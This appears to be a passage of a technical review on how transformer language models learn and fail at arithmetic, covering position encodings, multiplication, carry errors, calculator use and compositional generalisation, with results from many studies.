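A transformer needs a position encoding to represent where each token is in the text. An absolute encoding gives each position its own label, so a model trained only on five-digit numbers has never learned how to handle a sixth digit. A relative encoding represents the distance between two tokens instead, so what the model learns about neighbouring digits can apply anywhere in a number.

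In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) compared absolute and relative position encodings in models that produce the whole answer at once, all trained to add numbers of up to five digits. With absolute encodings, the best model got 3% of six-digit sums right and none of the longer ones. With relative encodings, the best scores were 99.9% on ten-digit sums, 98% on fifteen and 21% on twenty. Nearly all the failures on twenty-digit sums involved at least three carries, with two in a row. The models had apparently learned to add columns but still had trouble with chains of carries.

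Relative encodings weren't enough for multiplication. Models that could multiply five-digit numbers by three-digit ones scored 0% when the longer number had six digits. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples with 35-digit numbers taught a model to multiply numbers of that length, but it could no longer multiply five-digit ones.

A method called train set priming worked much better. Jelassi and colleagues put 50 examples with 35-digit numbers into a training set of 5,000, and the model reached nearly 100% accuracy on both lengths. Extending the model to six digits took only ten long examples.

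This is a very small number, but the model learned to multiply only numbers of the lengths it had examples of. Priming with 35-digit numbers didn't help with 34-digit ones, and priming with even lengths didn't help with odd ones. The researchers used 500 examples to cover every length from 6 to 35 digits. The count may understate how much the model saw, since the training program seems to have multiplied each long number by many different three-digit numbers.

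Researchers have extended the range further by building more of the method into the encoding. In *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2024) combined relative encodings with padding that keeps the digits aligned. Their models trained on five-digit sums and could then add numbers of almost 50 digits. For multiplication by a three-digit number, the researchers gave all of a number's digits the same position label. Models trained with five digits in the other number could then handle twenty.

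They also tried to teach the alignment through data. A script added zeros to the end of both numbers, turning 12 + 39 into 1200 + 3900, so that the model practised the same sum in different digit positions. The model learned these shifted sums almost perfectly but still failed on ordinary long ones, mostly by getting the last digit wrong. It had learned an accidental pattern in the shifted examples, where digits far to the left always came with zeros on the right. Even millions of examples generated this way would contain the same pattern.

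In *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) gave all the units digits one position label, all the tens digits another, and so on. They also had the model write running totals in a scratchpad. For 57 + 48 + 96, it writes 0, 57, 105 and 201, each with its digits reversed. A second set of labels shows which number to add next.

Cho and colleagues trained a transformer to add up to ten numbers of up to ten digits each, and it could then add thirty 30-digit numbers with at least 90% accuracy. A similar design for multiplication, also trained on up to ten digits, was at least 78% accurate when multiplying 20-digit numbers by 15-digit ones. These results are impressive for a transformer, but the researchers had specified which digits belong together and what to write down at each step. The model still had to learn how to carry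 out those steps.

### Why four-digit multiplication is hard to learn

Multiplication can defeat a model even at the length it trained on. The reason is easiest to see in a smaller example, 123 × 456:

| Column | Products | Total with carry | Digit | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 3×6 = 18 | 18 | 8 | 1 |
| Tens | 3×5 + 2×6 = 27 | 28 | 8 | 2 |
| Hundreds | 3×4 + 2×5 + 1×6 = 28 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
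| Thousands | 2×4 + 1×5 = 13 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| Ten thousands | 1×4 = 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Multiplying 123 by 456 gives 56088. The 0 in the hundreds column depends on the three products in that column and, through the carry, on the three products to its right. Changing 123 to 122 gives 55632, so a change to one input digit changes four of the five digits in the answer. To produce one token, the model has to combine information from many separate places, which computer scientists call a long-range dependency.

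In general, if a₀ and b₀ are the units digits of the two numbers, a₁ and b₁ the tens, and so on, then for column k:

- total with carry = (sum of all aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k) + carry from column k − 1
- digit = the last digit of this total
- new carry = the total divided by 10, rounded down

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 multiplications of two four-digit numbers. They wrote all the numbers backwards, which had been enough to make addition easy, but the model still got less than 1% of the answers right. A twelve-layer model did no better, and training the smaller one for more than four times as long didn't help.

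The small model got about 81% of individual digits right. If its errors had been spread evenly, about 19% of its eight-digit answers would have been correct (0.81^8). But almost every answer had a mistake in the middle. The model quickly learned the first digit and the last two, and later the third from last. It never learned to predict the four in between reliably.

Bai and colleagues describe this as a local optimum, where training can get stuck because no small change to the parameters reduces the error, even though a much better solution exists. Multiplication seems likely to cause this because learning only part of the method barely improves a model's predictions. In the hundreds column above, a model that computes two of the three products still can't predict the last digit of the total. It has to compute all three, add them and include the carry before its predictions improve much.

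With a different kind of training, called implicit chain of thought, the two-layer model reached 100% accuracy without writing any steps. Yuntian Deng and others developed this method, in which the training examples at first include the written steps. For 12 × 34, these are 12 × 4 = 48, 12 × 30 = 360 and the running total, 408. Each round of training removes a few more tokens of the steps until only the problem and answer remain.

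Bai and colleagues then examined how the model did this. The first layer combined pairs of digits and stored information about their products at various places in the text. When the model wrote a digit of the answer, the second layer retrieved the products needed for that digit from those places. The researchers could also recover the column totals from the model's internal state with a simple linear formula. This worked much less well on the model with standard training. In that model, changing a digit of the problem often had too little effect on the middle digits of the answer.

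This led the researchers to try a simpler remedy, giving the two-layer model an extra task during training: predicting each column's total, including the carry. For 123 × 456, the targets would be 18, 28, 30, 16 and 5. The model reached 99% accuracy without writing out any steps. Standard training had failed to teach it to compute these totals, and the researchers had to know the method themselves to choose them as targets. They acknowledge that this solution is specific to multiplication. They also tested only four-digit numbers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model could multiply longer ones.

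### Can more data make up for a poor training signal?

The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, a news article about the study, concludes that the right guidance matters more than extra parameters or data. The experiments support this for parameters but didn't include much larger datasets. MathGLM's results suggest more data can help. Its smallest version, with 10 million parameters, got 80% of four-digit multiplications right without training targets for the column totals.

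MathGLM trained on hundreds of times as many records as Bai and colleagues' model, although only some of them were multiplications. Its data also included many shorter problems, which may have helped it learn in stages. A large and varied dataset can get a model past the point where Bai and colleagues' model got stuck, but MathGLM still made mistakes after 50 million records. Standard training and implicit chain of thought used the same 80,800 problems, so the difference between less than 1% and 100% accuracy came from how the model trained on them.

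Better guidance and more data also solve different problems. Written steps helped Lee and colleagues' models learn addition from fewer examples, but did not help them add numbers longer than those in training. Relative encodings let Jelassi and colleagues' models add longer numbers without training on any. A developer who only needs reliable four-digit multiplication can therefore focus on the training signal, but one who needs multiplication to work at any length also needs a model that can apply the same rule at every position.

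Two recent studies designed the model around the calculation method. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the long-range dependency between digits comes from writing numbers in a line and using a transformer, not from multiplication itself. When multiplication is worked out on paper, each step involves only a few neighbouring digits.

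Wei arranged the products of every pair of binary digits, one from each number, in a grid. Multiplying 5 (101) by 7 (111), for example, starts with a grid of nine products. A network with 321 parameters then repeatedly updates every cell from its immediate neighbours, moving the products into one column and passing on the carries. It trained on numbers of 2 to 6 binary digits and made no mistakes in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits (about 1,200 decimal digits). Transformers trained on the same grid learned to predict single steps perfectly but failed when they had to repeat them on larger grids.

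The result is good evidence that a neural network can learn an exact rule from short examples. But Wei's grid contains all the products before the network starts, and the training data include the correct result of each step. The network only has to learn how to move and add numbers, so the experiment doesn't show that a network can easily discover multiplication from problems and answers alone.

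Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025), in *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, trained a network that moves around a grid and writes one symbol at a time. It learned by predicting the moves of a program that did the calculation correctly. From 225 additions of up to three digits, it learned to add 2,450-digit numbers without error in the tests. From 10,000 multiplications of up to five digits, it learned to multiply 180-digit numbers. They stopped there because the computer ran out of memory.

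Neither of these networks is a language model, so they don't refute Marcus, who suggested that hybrid systems might succeed. But they show how little data a model needs to learn the rule when it can repeat the same step and its training examples show each step. MathGLM trained on more than 200,000 times as many records as Papazov and colleagues used for addition.

### Models that write their own longer examples

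A standard transformer can also learn to add much longer numbers if its training data grow with its ability. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, started with a model trained on 2 million reversed sums of up to 16 digits. Unlike the models in the 2023 study, it could sometimes solve sums one digit longer than any it had trained on. So the researchers had it answer 50,000 sums with 17-digit numbers, added its answers to the training data, and trained it again, then did the same with 18 digits, and so on.

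The model eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, although nobody had given it a correct answer for any sum longer than 16 digits. It had no position encoding or special architecture. The original correct examples stayed in the training data throughout, which is a known protection against model collapse.

A calculator could have supplied all the longer answers for addition, so the method saves little work. It is more interesting as evidence that a model can extend its abilities beyond the examples people give it. But the model trains on every length in turn, so by the end a 100-digit sum is no longer an unfamiliar kind of problem. The final score therefore doesn't show that the model could add numbers of any length.

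Multiplication was harder, even with written steps. The model's wrong answers went into the next round's training data and led to more wrong answers, until the process broke down. Two simple filters fixed this. One removed answers whose length was suspicious, and the other chose between answers by majority vote. The problems also had to get harder gradually, because a model given problems too far beyond its current ability made too many errors to learn from.

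## What arithmetic mistakes do large models still make, and why?

The models in the last section were small, and most were trained only on arithmetic. Large commercial models have probably seen far more sums, as well as textbooks that explain how to add, but they still get long sums wrong when they can't use a calculator. Most of their mistakes fall into two kinds.

### Shifted numbers and borderline carries

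In the addition test from the first section, Bie and colleagues found that all six OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models that couldn't run code became less accurate as the numbers got longer. Most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. The marking was lenient, since it accepted any response that contained the correct sum.

One common mistake is misalignment. When people add on paper, they line up the units of the two numbers and get 555555 + 123456 = 679011. If the second number slips one place to the left, the sum becomes 555555 + 1234560 = 1790115. If it slips one place to the right, the answer has the digits of 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. Bie and colleagues classed a wrong answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched those of a sum with one number shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would match about 0.002% of the time.

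The other common mistake is a close carry error, which happens when a column's sum is 10 or just below it. In 352 + 243 = 595, the tens add up to 9, so there is nothing to carry. A model that carries anyway gives an answer in the six hundreds. In 342 + 238 = 580, the units add up to 10, and a model that misses the carry starts its answer with 57.

A model that writes from left to right has to work out carries in advance, which is hardest when the digits in a column add up to 9. If the tens digits add up to 4, they can't produce a carry, and if they add up to 15, they must. If they add up to 9, whether they produce a carry depends on the units, so the model has to look further ahead.

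Carrying errors and misaligned numbers together account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Opus 4.1 mostly made carrying errors, while the other two mostly misaligned the numbers.

Carrying errors alone can make a long sum wrong, even if the model rarely makes them. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 19 add up to 9 or 10, so about a fifth of columns are borderline for carrying, and a 75-digit sum has about 15 of them. If the model gets each borderline column wrong with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all n right with probability (1 − p)^n. For 15 borderline columns, that is 86% when p is 1% and 46% when p is 5%.

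Bie and colleagues tested this formula on sums with exactly 15 close carries by counting how many of those carries each model got right before its first mistake. The counts were often near the prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models did better than predicted on the last close carry, perhaps because few digits are left to look ahead to.

### Digits in groups of three

How often models misalign digits seems to depend partly on how the tokenizer splits numbers. GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 123456 becomes 123 and 456, and 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. The token 456 stands for 456 units in the first number and 456 tens in the second, and the model can tell which only from what follows it.

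GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, so that no one- or two-digit token was left over at the end. This is why it sometimes did better on longer sums than on slightly shorter ones. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 also appear to use three-digit tokens, and they most often misaligned numbers by exactly three places. Gemini and Gemma models, which use one-digit tokens, usually misaligned them by one place.

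Models that use single-digit tokens misaligned numbers more often overall, so those tokens don't solve the problem. The mixture of long and short tokens may be the cause. In an earlier study that Bie and colleagues cite, Singh and Strouse made GPT-4 more accurate without new training data by using separators to group digits from the right, as in 1,234,567.

### Have newer models stopped making these mistakes?

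Bie and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier and asked for answers without written steps, which makes the task harder. The strongest models of 2026 do much better on at least some problems. *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal online test, gives each model seven multiplications, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, five times each. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 30 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got 10.

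In May 2025, no model had solved the nine-digit problem, but the checking program rounded the expected answer at the time, so it may have rejected correct answers. The test is also so small that a model with 95% accuracy has a 17% chance of a perfect score (0.95^35). The digits of the hardest problem run in order, so its answer could easily be in the training data.

Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, used 10,000 multiplications and found much lower accuracy. They measured difficulty by multiplying the total number of digits in a problem by the number of digits that aren't zero. For example, 47 × 36 has a load of 4 × 4 = 16. They then fitted a curve to each model's results. For numbers without zeros, the curves give these accuracies:

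| Model | Two 3-digit numbers (load 36) | Two 4-digit numbers (load 64) | Two 5-digit numbers (load 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 18% | under 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 68% | under 1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 98% | 67% | 3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to a load of 100, and began making them only at around 360, on problems such as 1632178320 × 5683473970. However, it produced at least ten times as many tokens as the other models and took over an hour on a set of problems that they finished in minutes. It was probably writing out long calculations, so its score reflects much more working than theirs do.

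This may also explain why GPT-5.5 could multiply nine-digit numbers in the informal test, while GPT-5.4 struggled with five-digit ones here. At least some models in the informal test wrote out their working. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote 8,901,234 as 9,000,000 − 98,766 to simplify a problem.

Balter and colleagues also presented the same problems as number words, images and audio. The models could read the numbers almost perfectly in every format, so most of their mistakes were in the calculation.

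Average accuracy can hide mistakes on very small problems. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) measured the zero-error horizon, the largest problem size up to which a model gets every answer right. When asked for only the answer, GPT-5.2 correctly multiplied every pair of numbers up to 126, but it gave 127 × 82 as 10314 instead of 10414. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, both scored 98.6% on products of numbers up to 99, but the smaller model first failed at 34 and the larger at 43.

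The horizon varies with the wording of the question, and a single error can lower it a lot. This makes it a poor way to rank models, but a useful warning for someone who needs every answer to be right.

There is less evidence on the models of autumn 2026. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports numerical errors for GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 models on engineering calculations. Most errors were below 0.05%, but a few were between 4% and 33%. Rounding in an engineering formula can cause deviations as small as 0.05%, so these results are a weak test of whether a model gets every digit right.

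### What models do instead of long addition

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, looked inside Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, as it added three ten-digit numbers. They suggest that it doesn't work out carries as whole numbers. It keeps a running estimate of how much is arriving from the right, which they call the carry potential:

carry potential = (total of the next column) / 10 + (total of the column after that) / 100 + …

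In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11. The carry potential for the hundreds is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives a carry of 1, so the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the answer is 651.

In their noisy quantisation model, the estimate is slightly off, and the language model makes a mistake if the error pushes it past a whole number. The noise that best fitted Qwen3-4B's mistakes had a standard deviation of about 0.05. At 1.51, that is practically never enough to matter. But in 123 + 342 + 433 = 898, the carry potential for the hundreds is 0.98. With the same noise, the estimate would exceed 1 about 34% of the time, and the answer would start with 9. At a potential of 0.90, the risk would be only 2%. (The noise is probably lower for sums this short.)

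As predicted, Qwen3-4B's off-by-one errors were concentrated where the carry potential was close to a whole number. This pattern also fits the close carry errors in much larger models. When two numbers are added, a column total of 9 corresponds to a carry potential between 0.9 and 1, and a total of 10 to a carry potential between 1 and 1.1.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether the estimate affects the answer. When they pushed the model's internal state toward a larger or smaller carry, the digit it wrote changed. Borderline cases needed a smaller push. In another experiment, they trained simple classifiers to read the column total and the carry from the internal state, then used them to correct the model's digits. The model originally got 86% of the digits right. Supplying the true carry raised this to 96%, but supplying the true column total raised it only to 90.5%. Carries were therefore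 the main weakness, at least in this one small model.

Other researchers have found that models represent numbers with repeating patterns, a little like positions on several clocks. On a ten-hour clock, moving 7 hours on from 5 leads to 2, the last digit of 12. A two-hour clock shows whether a number is odd or even, and a very slow clock shows its approximate size. *"Close enough?"*, a study of multiplication errors discussed below, summarises several papers on this. In one, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models place numbers along a helix, a spiral that combines these clocks with a straight line for size, and add two numbers by combining their helices.

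Nikankin and colleagues found that a sum activates several separate rules of thumb in a model. Each is unreliable alone, but together they usually lead to the right answer. This would explain why wrong answers often look plausible, since a model can get the size right without getting every digit right. It would also help explain why models can fail to find the last digit of a product yet succeed with the first, as the survey by Song and colleagues reports. That pattern is odd because the last digit is the easiest to work out on paper, since it depends only on the last digits of the two numbers.

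Memorization also affects accuracy, mostly in small models. The smallest Qwen2.5 model that Sato tested gave 2 as the answer to 1 × 1. It was somewhat more accurate on problems with numbers that are common in web text (a correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.04 for the 72-billion-parameter version). The larger models tended to make mistakes a person might make, such as answering 1006 instead of 986 for 34 × 29.

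Training on synthetic examples of a proper method may not fix these habits, and it made two Qwen3-VL models less accurate in a study by Balter and colleagues. They trained separate copies of each model on about 1,000 generated examples of long multiplication, of splitting a number into parts, or of rounding and correcting. They compared the copies' answers with the original model's on 144 problems, which gave 432 comparisons for each model. For the smaller model, training turned 113 right answers into wrong ones and corrected one wrong answer. For the larger model, it turned 117 right answers into wrong ones and corrected four.

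A copy trained on the style of the worked examples, but not on any particular method, also got worse, so the unfamiliar style may have caused much of the decline. The dataset was also small, at a thousand examples. Still, the experiment shows that training on correct examples of a correct method can make a model's arithmetic less accurate.

### Multiplication mistakes that keep odd and even right

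In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) checked whether noisy carries also explain multiplication errors. They gave five small models 16,991 problems, including every product of one- and two-digit numbers and samples of larger products, up to three digits by four. Each model had to complete a prompt like "47 × 36 =" straight away.

The noisy quantisation model fitted multiplication badly, even worse than assuming the same error rate everywhere. This is probably partly because multiplication involves many partial products, whose errors mix together. Carries also vary much more than in addition. The carry potential in a sum of three numbers stays below 3, but in 99 × 99 it reaches 17.

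When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit of an answer wrong, it usually replaced an odd digit with another odd one or an even digit with another even one. For example, it might give 47 × 36 as 1672 instead of 1692. Four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity as the right one, so random guessing would preserve parity about 44% of the time, but Qwen3.5-2B preserved it in 92.7% of its 3,542 wrong tens digits.

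| Model | Correct answers | Wrong tens digits that were correctly odd or even |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0% | 45.2% |

Bolton and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.5-2B tracks parity (odd or even) more reliably than exact digits. This fits the idea of several clocks, but they didn't look inside the model to check. Llama and Gemma showed no such pattern, possibly because they were close to guessing on the harder problems. Qwen3.5-2B's errors in the highest columns of the longest products were mostly off by one, as in addition.

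In the same table, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which its developers trained specially for mathematics, did worse than the smaller, general-purpose Qwen3.5-0.8B. This is only weak evidence against the idea that training on mathematics teaches calculation, because the two models come from different generations and so also differ in general training data and design. The specialised model may also have learned mainly from worked solutions, which would help little when it has to answer immediately. A fairer comparison would be between Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and the general Qwen2.5 model of the same size. Larger models didn't always do better even within one generation, since Qwen3.5-0.8B also beat Qwen3.5-2B.

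Models can still make arithmetic mistakes when they write out the steps. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), Qwen3-8B multiplies 62 by 79 step by step. It correctly finds that 9 × 62 = 558 and 70 × 62 = 4340, but adds them to get 4858 instead of 4898. After reinforcement learning, the model got this problem right.

### What a calculator fixes

A calculator removes nearly all these errors if the model uses it properly. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, gave models a calculator and let them decide when to use it. One test had school word problems with large numbers, another had products of two to seven numbers, and the third asked for squares of numbers with up to 40 digits. The table shows the share of correct answers for three of the models, with the share of problems on which they used the calculator in brackets:

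| Model | Word problems | Products | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B (instruct version) | 59% (56%) | 100% (100%) | 95% (100%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 51% (5%) | 29% (11%) | 35% (56%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2% (97%) | 0% (100%) | 0% (100%) |

Qwen3-30B had almost no trouble with pure calculation but failed four in ten word problems, where the model also has to work out what to calculate. Mistral usually didn't use the calculator, even when it needed to. Llama used it for every square and got none of them right. When Wu and colleagues required it to use the calculator on the word problems, ten wrong answers became right, but 219 right answers became wrong.

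Weak models and a limit of 512 tokens per response partly explain these failures. But GPT-5.5 also skipped many calculator calls that would have helped on the word problems. A model can easily skip the calculator because a sum is small, and then get the sum wrong.

Most of the remaining errors are in choosing what to calculate. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) sorted a model's mistakes in Countdown, the number game from the section on making data. Without a calculator, the model often made arithmetic errors with both three and four starting numbers. With four, it was also much more likely to finish with a valid calculation that missed the target, and a calculator can't help it choose which numbers to combine.

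Models have the same problem in medicine, where the stakes are higher. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Goodell and colleagues in which ChatGPT, without tools, gave wrong answers in about a third of trials on 48 clinical calculations. To calculate a risk score, a model has to choose the right formula, find the patient's values in a doctor's notes, and then do the arithmetic. Code can do the arithmetic, but Goodell and colleagues got more accurate results from calculators built for each task, which already contain the formula, than from letting the model write code.

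### Does using a calculator count as reasoning?

One argument for counting answers that a model gets with a tool is that people use aids too. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) describes a hypothetical man who knows only how to add single digits and carry. With enough paper, he can multiply numbers of any length by repeating those steps. Most people would say that he can multiply, although he couldn't do it without the paper. In most real problems, deciding when and what to calculate is also harder than doing the calculation, and few employers mind if an engineer uses a computer for that.

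The comparison is a better argument for letting models write out their steps than for giving them calculators. The man uses paper only to store intermediate results and applies the rule himself, as a model does when it writes out a long multiplication. Handing the problem to someone else, which is closer to using a calculator, would show only that he knew whom to ask.

Bie and colleagues accept that tools could probably fix addition, but they don't think developers can make a general-purpose system reliable by patching each weakness as it turns up. They use addition as a test because its answers are easy to check. A model that fails at it in unexpected ways may fail similarly at tasks whose answers are hard to check. Song and colleagues note that widespread tool use is drawing attention away from research on how models do arithmetic themselves.

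Tools may also make the rest of a model's reasoning worse. *From Proof to Program* (2025) compared solutions by models with and without the ability to run code. With code, the models made fewer arithmetic and algebra errors but more logical errors and unjustified assumptions, and fewer of their solutions were error-free. GPT-5 graded the solutions, so some of this could reflect its criteria for a proper argument. A numerical check by computer can be good evidence for an answer but still leave a gap in a proof.

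None of this matters much to someone who wants the right total on an invoice, and a model with a calculator is the sensible choice for them. But the hope described at the start was that a model would learn the rule for adding from enough examples. A correct sum from a calculator is not evidence that the model has learned it, because a programmer wrote the rule into the calculator.

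## Can models solve problems harder than, or combined differently from, those they trained on?

In arithmetic, a harder problem usually just has longer numbers. In other areas of mathematics, a problem can also be harder because it combines two methods, or because the obvious method takes too long. Researchers call it compositional generalisation when a model solves problems that combine familiar skills in new ways. Most of the evidence comes from small open models that researchers trained on generated problems.

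### Harder instances, combined skills and new strategies

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from 40 problem generators covering arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic. Each generator produces problems that require one method, at a difficulty the researchers can set, and a program computes the answers. The benchmark's three tests are modelled on the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's classification of creativity.

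The first test uses harder versions of problems the model trained on. For example, a model trains on counting the rectangles whose sides lie along the sides or diagonals of a regular octagon, then has to count them in a regular 12-sided polygon. The same method works, but there are many more rectangles to find.

The second test combines two skills that the model has practised separately. One is finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, such as 21385 and 2961. Dividing 21385 by 2961 leaves a remainder of 658, and dividing 2961 by 658 leaves 329, which divides 658 exactly and so is the answer. The other is finding the roots of a polynomial by factorising it. The combined problem asks for the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factorise into (x³ − 1)(x² + 1) and (x² − 4)(x² + 1), so the answer is x² + 1.

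In the third test, the practised method no longer works well and the model needs a different one. A training problem asks how many different five-letter words one can make from three c's, two a's and two t's. Counting by the number of c's gives 40 words with three, 60 with two and 30 with one, for a total of 130. The test problem asks for words of length n, with n − 1 copies each of three letters. Counting case by case would take very long here. It is faster to take the 3ⁿ words possible with unlimited letters and subtract the three that repeat one letter n times, which leaves 3ⁿ − 3.

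### What 1,000 training problems achieved

Sun, Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning, using 1,000 problems in each experiment. For the first test, they trained it on problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2, then tested it on new problems at those levels and at level 3. The table shows its gains in percentage points. The averages come from Dziri (2025), an article also called *OMEGA*.

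| Problems | Gain at the trained levels | Gain on harder problems |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra logic | 61 | 53 |
| Geometry | 31 | 8 |
| Average | 38 | 19 |

Zebra puzzles give clues about several people, such as who lives next to whom and who owns which pet, and only one arrangement fits. The model started at 30% on these and at less than 15% in geometry. Sun, Hu and colleagues suggest that the model may have seen too little geometry in pretraining to improve through rewards. The two subjects may also not be comparable, since the step from level 2 to level 3 may be larger in one than in the other.

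The results for greatest common divisors were worse. Training on levels 1 and 2 raised the score at level 3 from 6% to 10%, but training on levels 1 to 4 left the score at level 5 unchanged at 3%. The method is the same at every level, so these scores are some evidence that the model didn't learn it. They are not conclusive, because the levels depend on the size of the answer, and a model that knows the method can still get a long division wrong.

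The model improved little on problems that combined skills. After practising the skills separately, it often scored above 69% on each. Its score on one skill, rotating polygons, rose almost 70 points from 13%. Yet its gains on the combinations were mostly 6 points or less, and it gained nothing on problems combining greatest common divisors with polynomial roots. Some loss is expected, because a model that gets each of two parts right 70% of the time will get both right only 49% of the time. Some skills also stayed weak, such as a pattern-matching task where the score rose only from 6% to 22%. But the results on the combinations were generally much worse than these two factors would explain.

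Practising the two most successful pairs of skills raised scores on the combined problems by 7.5 and 15 points. Replacing one of the practised skills with a similar one shrank the gain considerably, and replacing both often eliminated it or turned it into a loss. The model had therefore benefited from practising those particular skills, not just from more mathematics.

Problems that needed a new strategy were the hardest. The model's score on them stayed near zero in most of the seven categories. In one category it gained 10 points, but only because the old method still worked on some of the simpler problems. In another, on matrix rank, training raised the model's score on familiar problems by 56 points but lowered its score on problems that needed a new approach from 70% to 40%. Practising one method had apparently made the model less likely to try others.

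A thousand problems is very few compared with the millions in the datasets described earlier, and the researchers trained only two models, both with about 7 billion parameters. OMEGA therefore can't show what training on far more problems would do. Sun, Hu and colleagues accept that targeted training data could fix many of the failures, but they worry that such fixes would hide a deeper weakness. The fixes may be enough for a developer, but once a kind of problem is in the training data, success on it no longer counts as extrapolation.

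The researchers also tested four reasoning models from early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini. They solved nearly all the easiest problems and almost none of the hardest. According to Dziri, two or three extra steps could cut accuracy from 80% to almost zero. Allowing up to 32 attempts at each problem helped at moderate difficulty but not at the highest level of one letter-arranging task, although a program can solve an example of that task by tracking just 36 intermediate states.

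Arithmetic was not the main obstacle for DeepSeek-R1 on matrix problems. As the matrices grew, the share of its text devoted to calculation fell from about 65% to below 40%, and it guessed more, even though the calculations it did write were more accurate. It also abandoned correct answers, which had appeared at some point in about 38% of its wrong responses at the easiest level. Much stronger models have since replaced all four models, so these scores are weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 can do.

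### Combining skills in a program

Several of the same researchers later got a very different result for combined skills. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside a polygon and give a ball's exact position at a certain time. The training set had 6,000 basic tasks, 1,000 from each of six families, which included rotating containers, moving containers and gravity.

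For about 200 training steps, the model hardly ever succeeded. Then its success rate on the training tasks jumped to around 70%. Such a sudden improvement after a long plateau is called grokking.

The trained model solved 60% to 70% of tasks that combined two families, such as a moving container with gravity, although it had never trained on such a combination. Before training, it had solved almost none. On harder versions of the familiar tasks, accuracy declined gradually, as in OMEGA. The model solved 70% to 85% of the basic tasks, 50% to 75% of the easy ones, 15% to 50% of the medium ones and less than 10% of the hard ones.

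Sun, Cao and colleagues think the combinations were easier here because of how the parts fit together. A program for a moving container with gravity only has to join the code for each. In OMEGA's polynomial problem, the solver has to notice that factorising helps to find a common divisor, which is a new idea. This difference is convincing, but the programming experiment also used a newer model and six times as many training problems, so it can't show how much the type of task mattered.

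In both experiments, models had little success with new strategies. In the programming version, the model solved almost none of the test tasks, which had special starting conditions that, for example, made a ball bounce straight up and down forever. The researchers attribute this to the tasks requiring a new method, but one may not be necessary, since a sufficiently accurate simulation should handle a repeating path like any other.

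### Longer problems and new patterns

A problem with more parts is often both longer and structured differently, and either difference could make a model fail. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separated the two using Countdown, a game where a model combines numbers to reach a target. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three or four numbers.

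In a test on longer puzzles, the models had 32 attempts at each one. They solved 68% to 75% of those with five numbers at least once and 41% to 45% of those with six, compared with at least 94% of those with four. The models clearly learned something that works beyond the trained length, but a model that needs up to 32 attempts is not yet reliable.

To test structure, the researchers kept the length the same and removed every puzzle built on the pattern A ÷ B + C from the training data. They also removed its extensions to four numbers, such as A ÷ B + C + D. The smallest model still learned to use these patterns correctly. The untrained model could already write expressions of this form, but hardly ever did so for the puzzles that needed them.

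The model may have had some practice with the missing pattern, because a puzzle can have more than one solution. The numbers 6, 3 and 2 make 4 as 6 × 2 ÷ 3, but also as 6 ÷ 3 + 2. If puzzles like this remained in the training set, the model could have found the pattern itself and been rewarded for it. It is difficult to keep a pattern out of reinforcement learning completely, since the model writes its own solutions.

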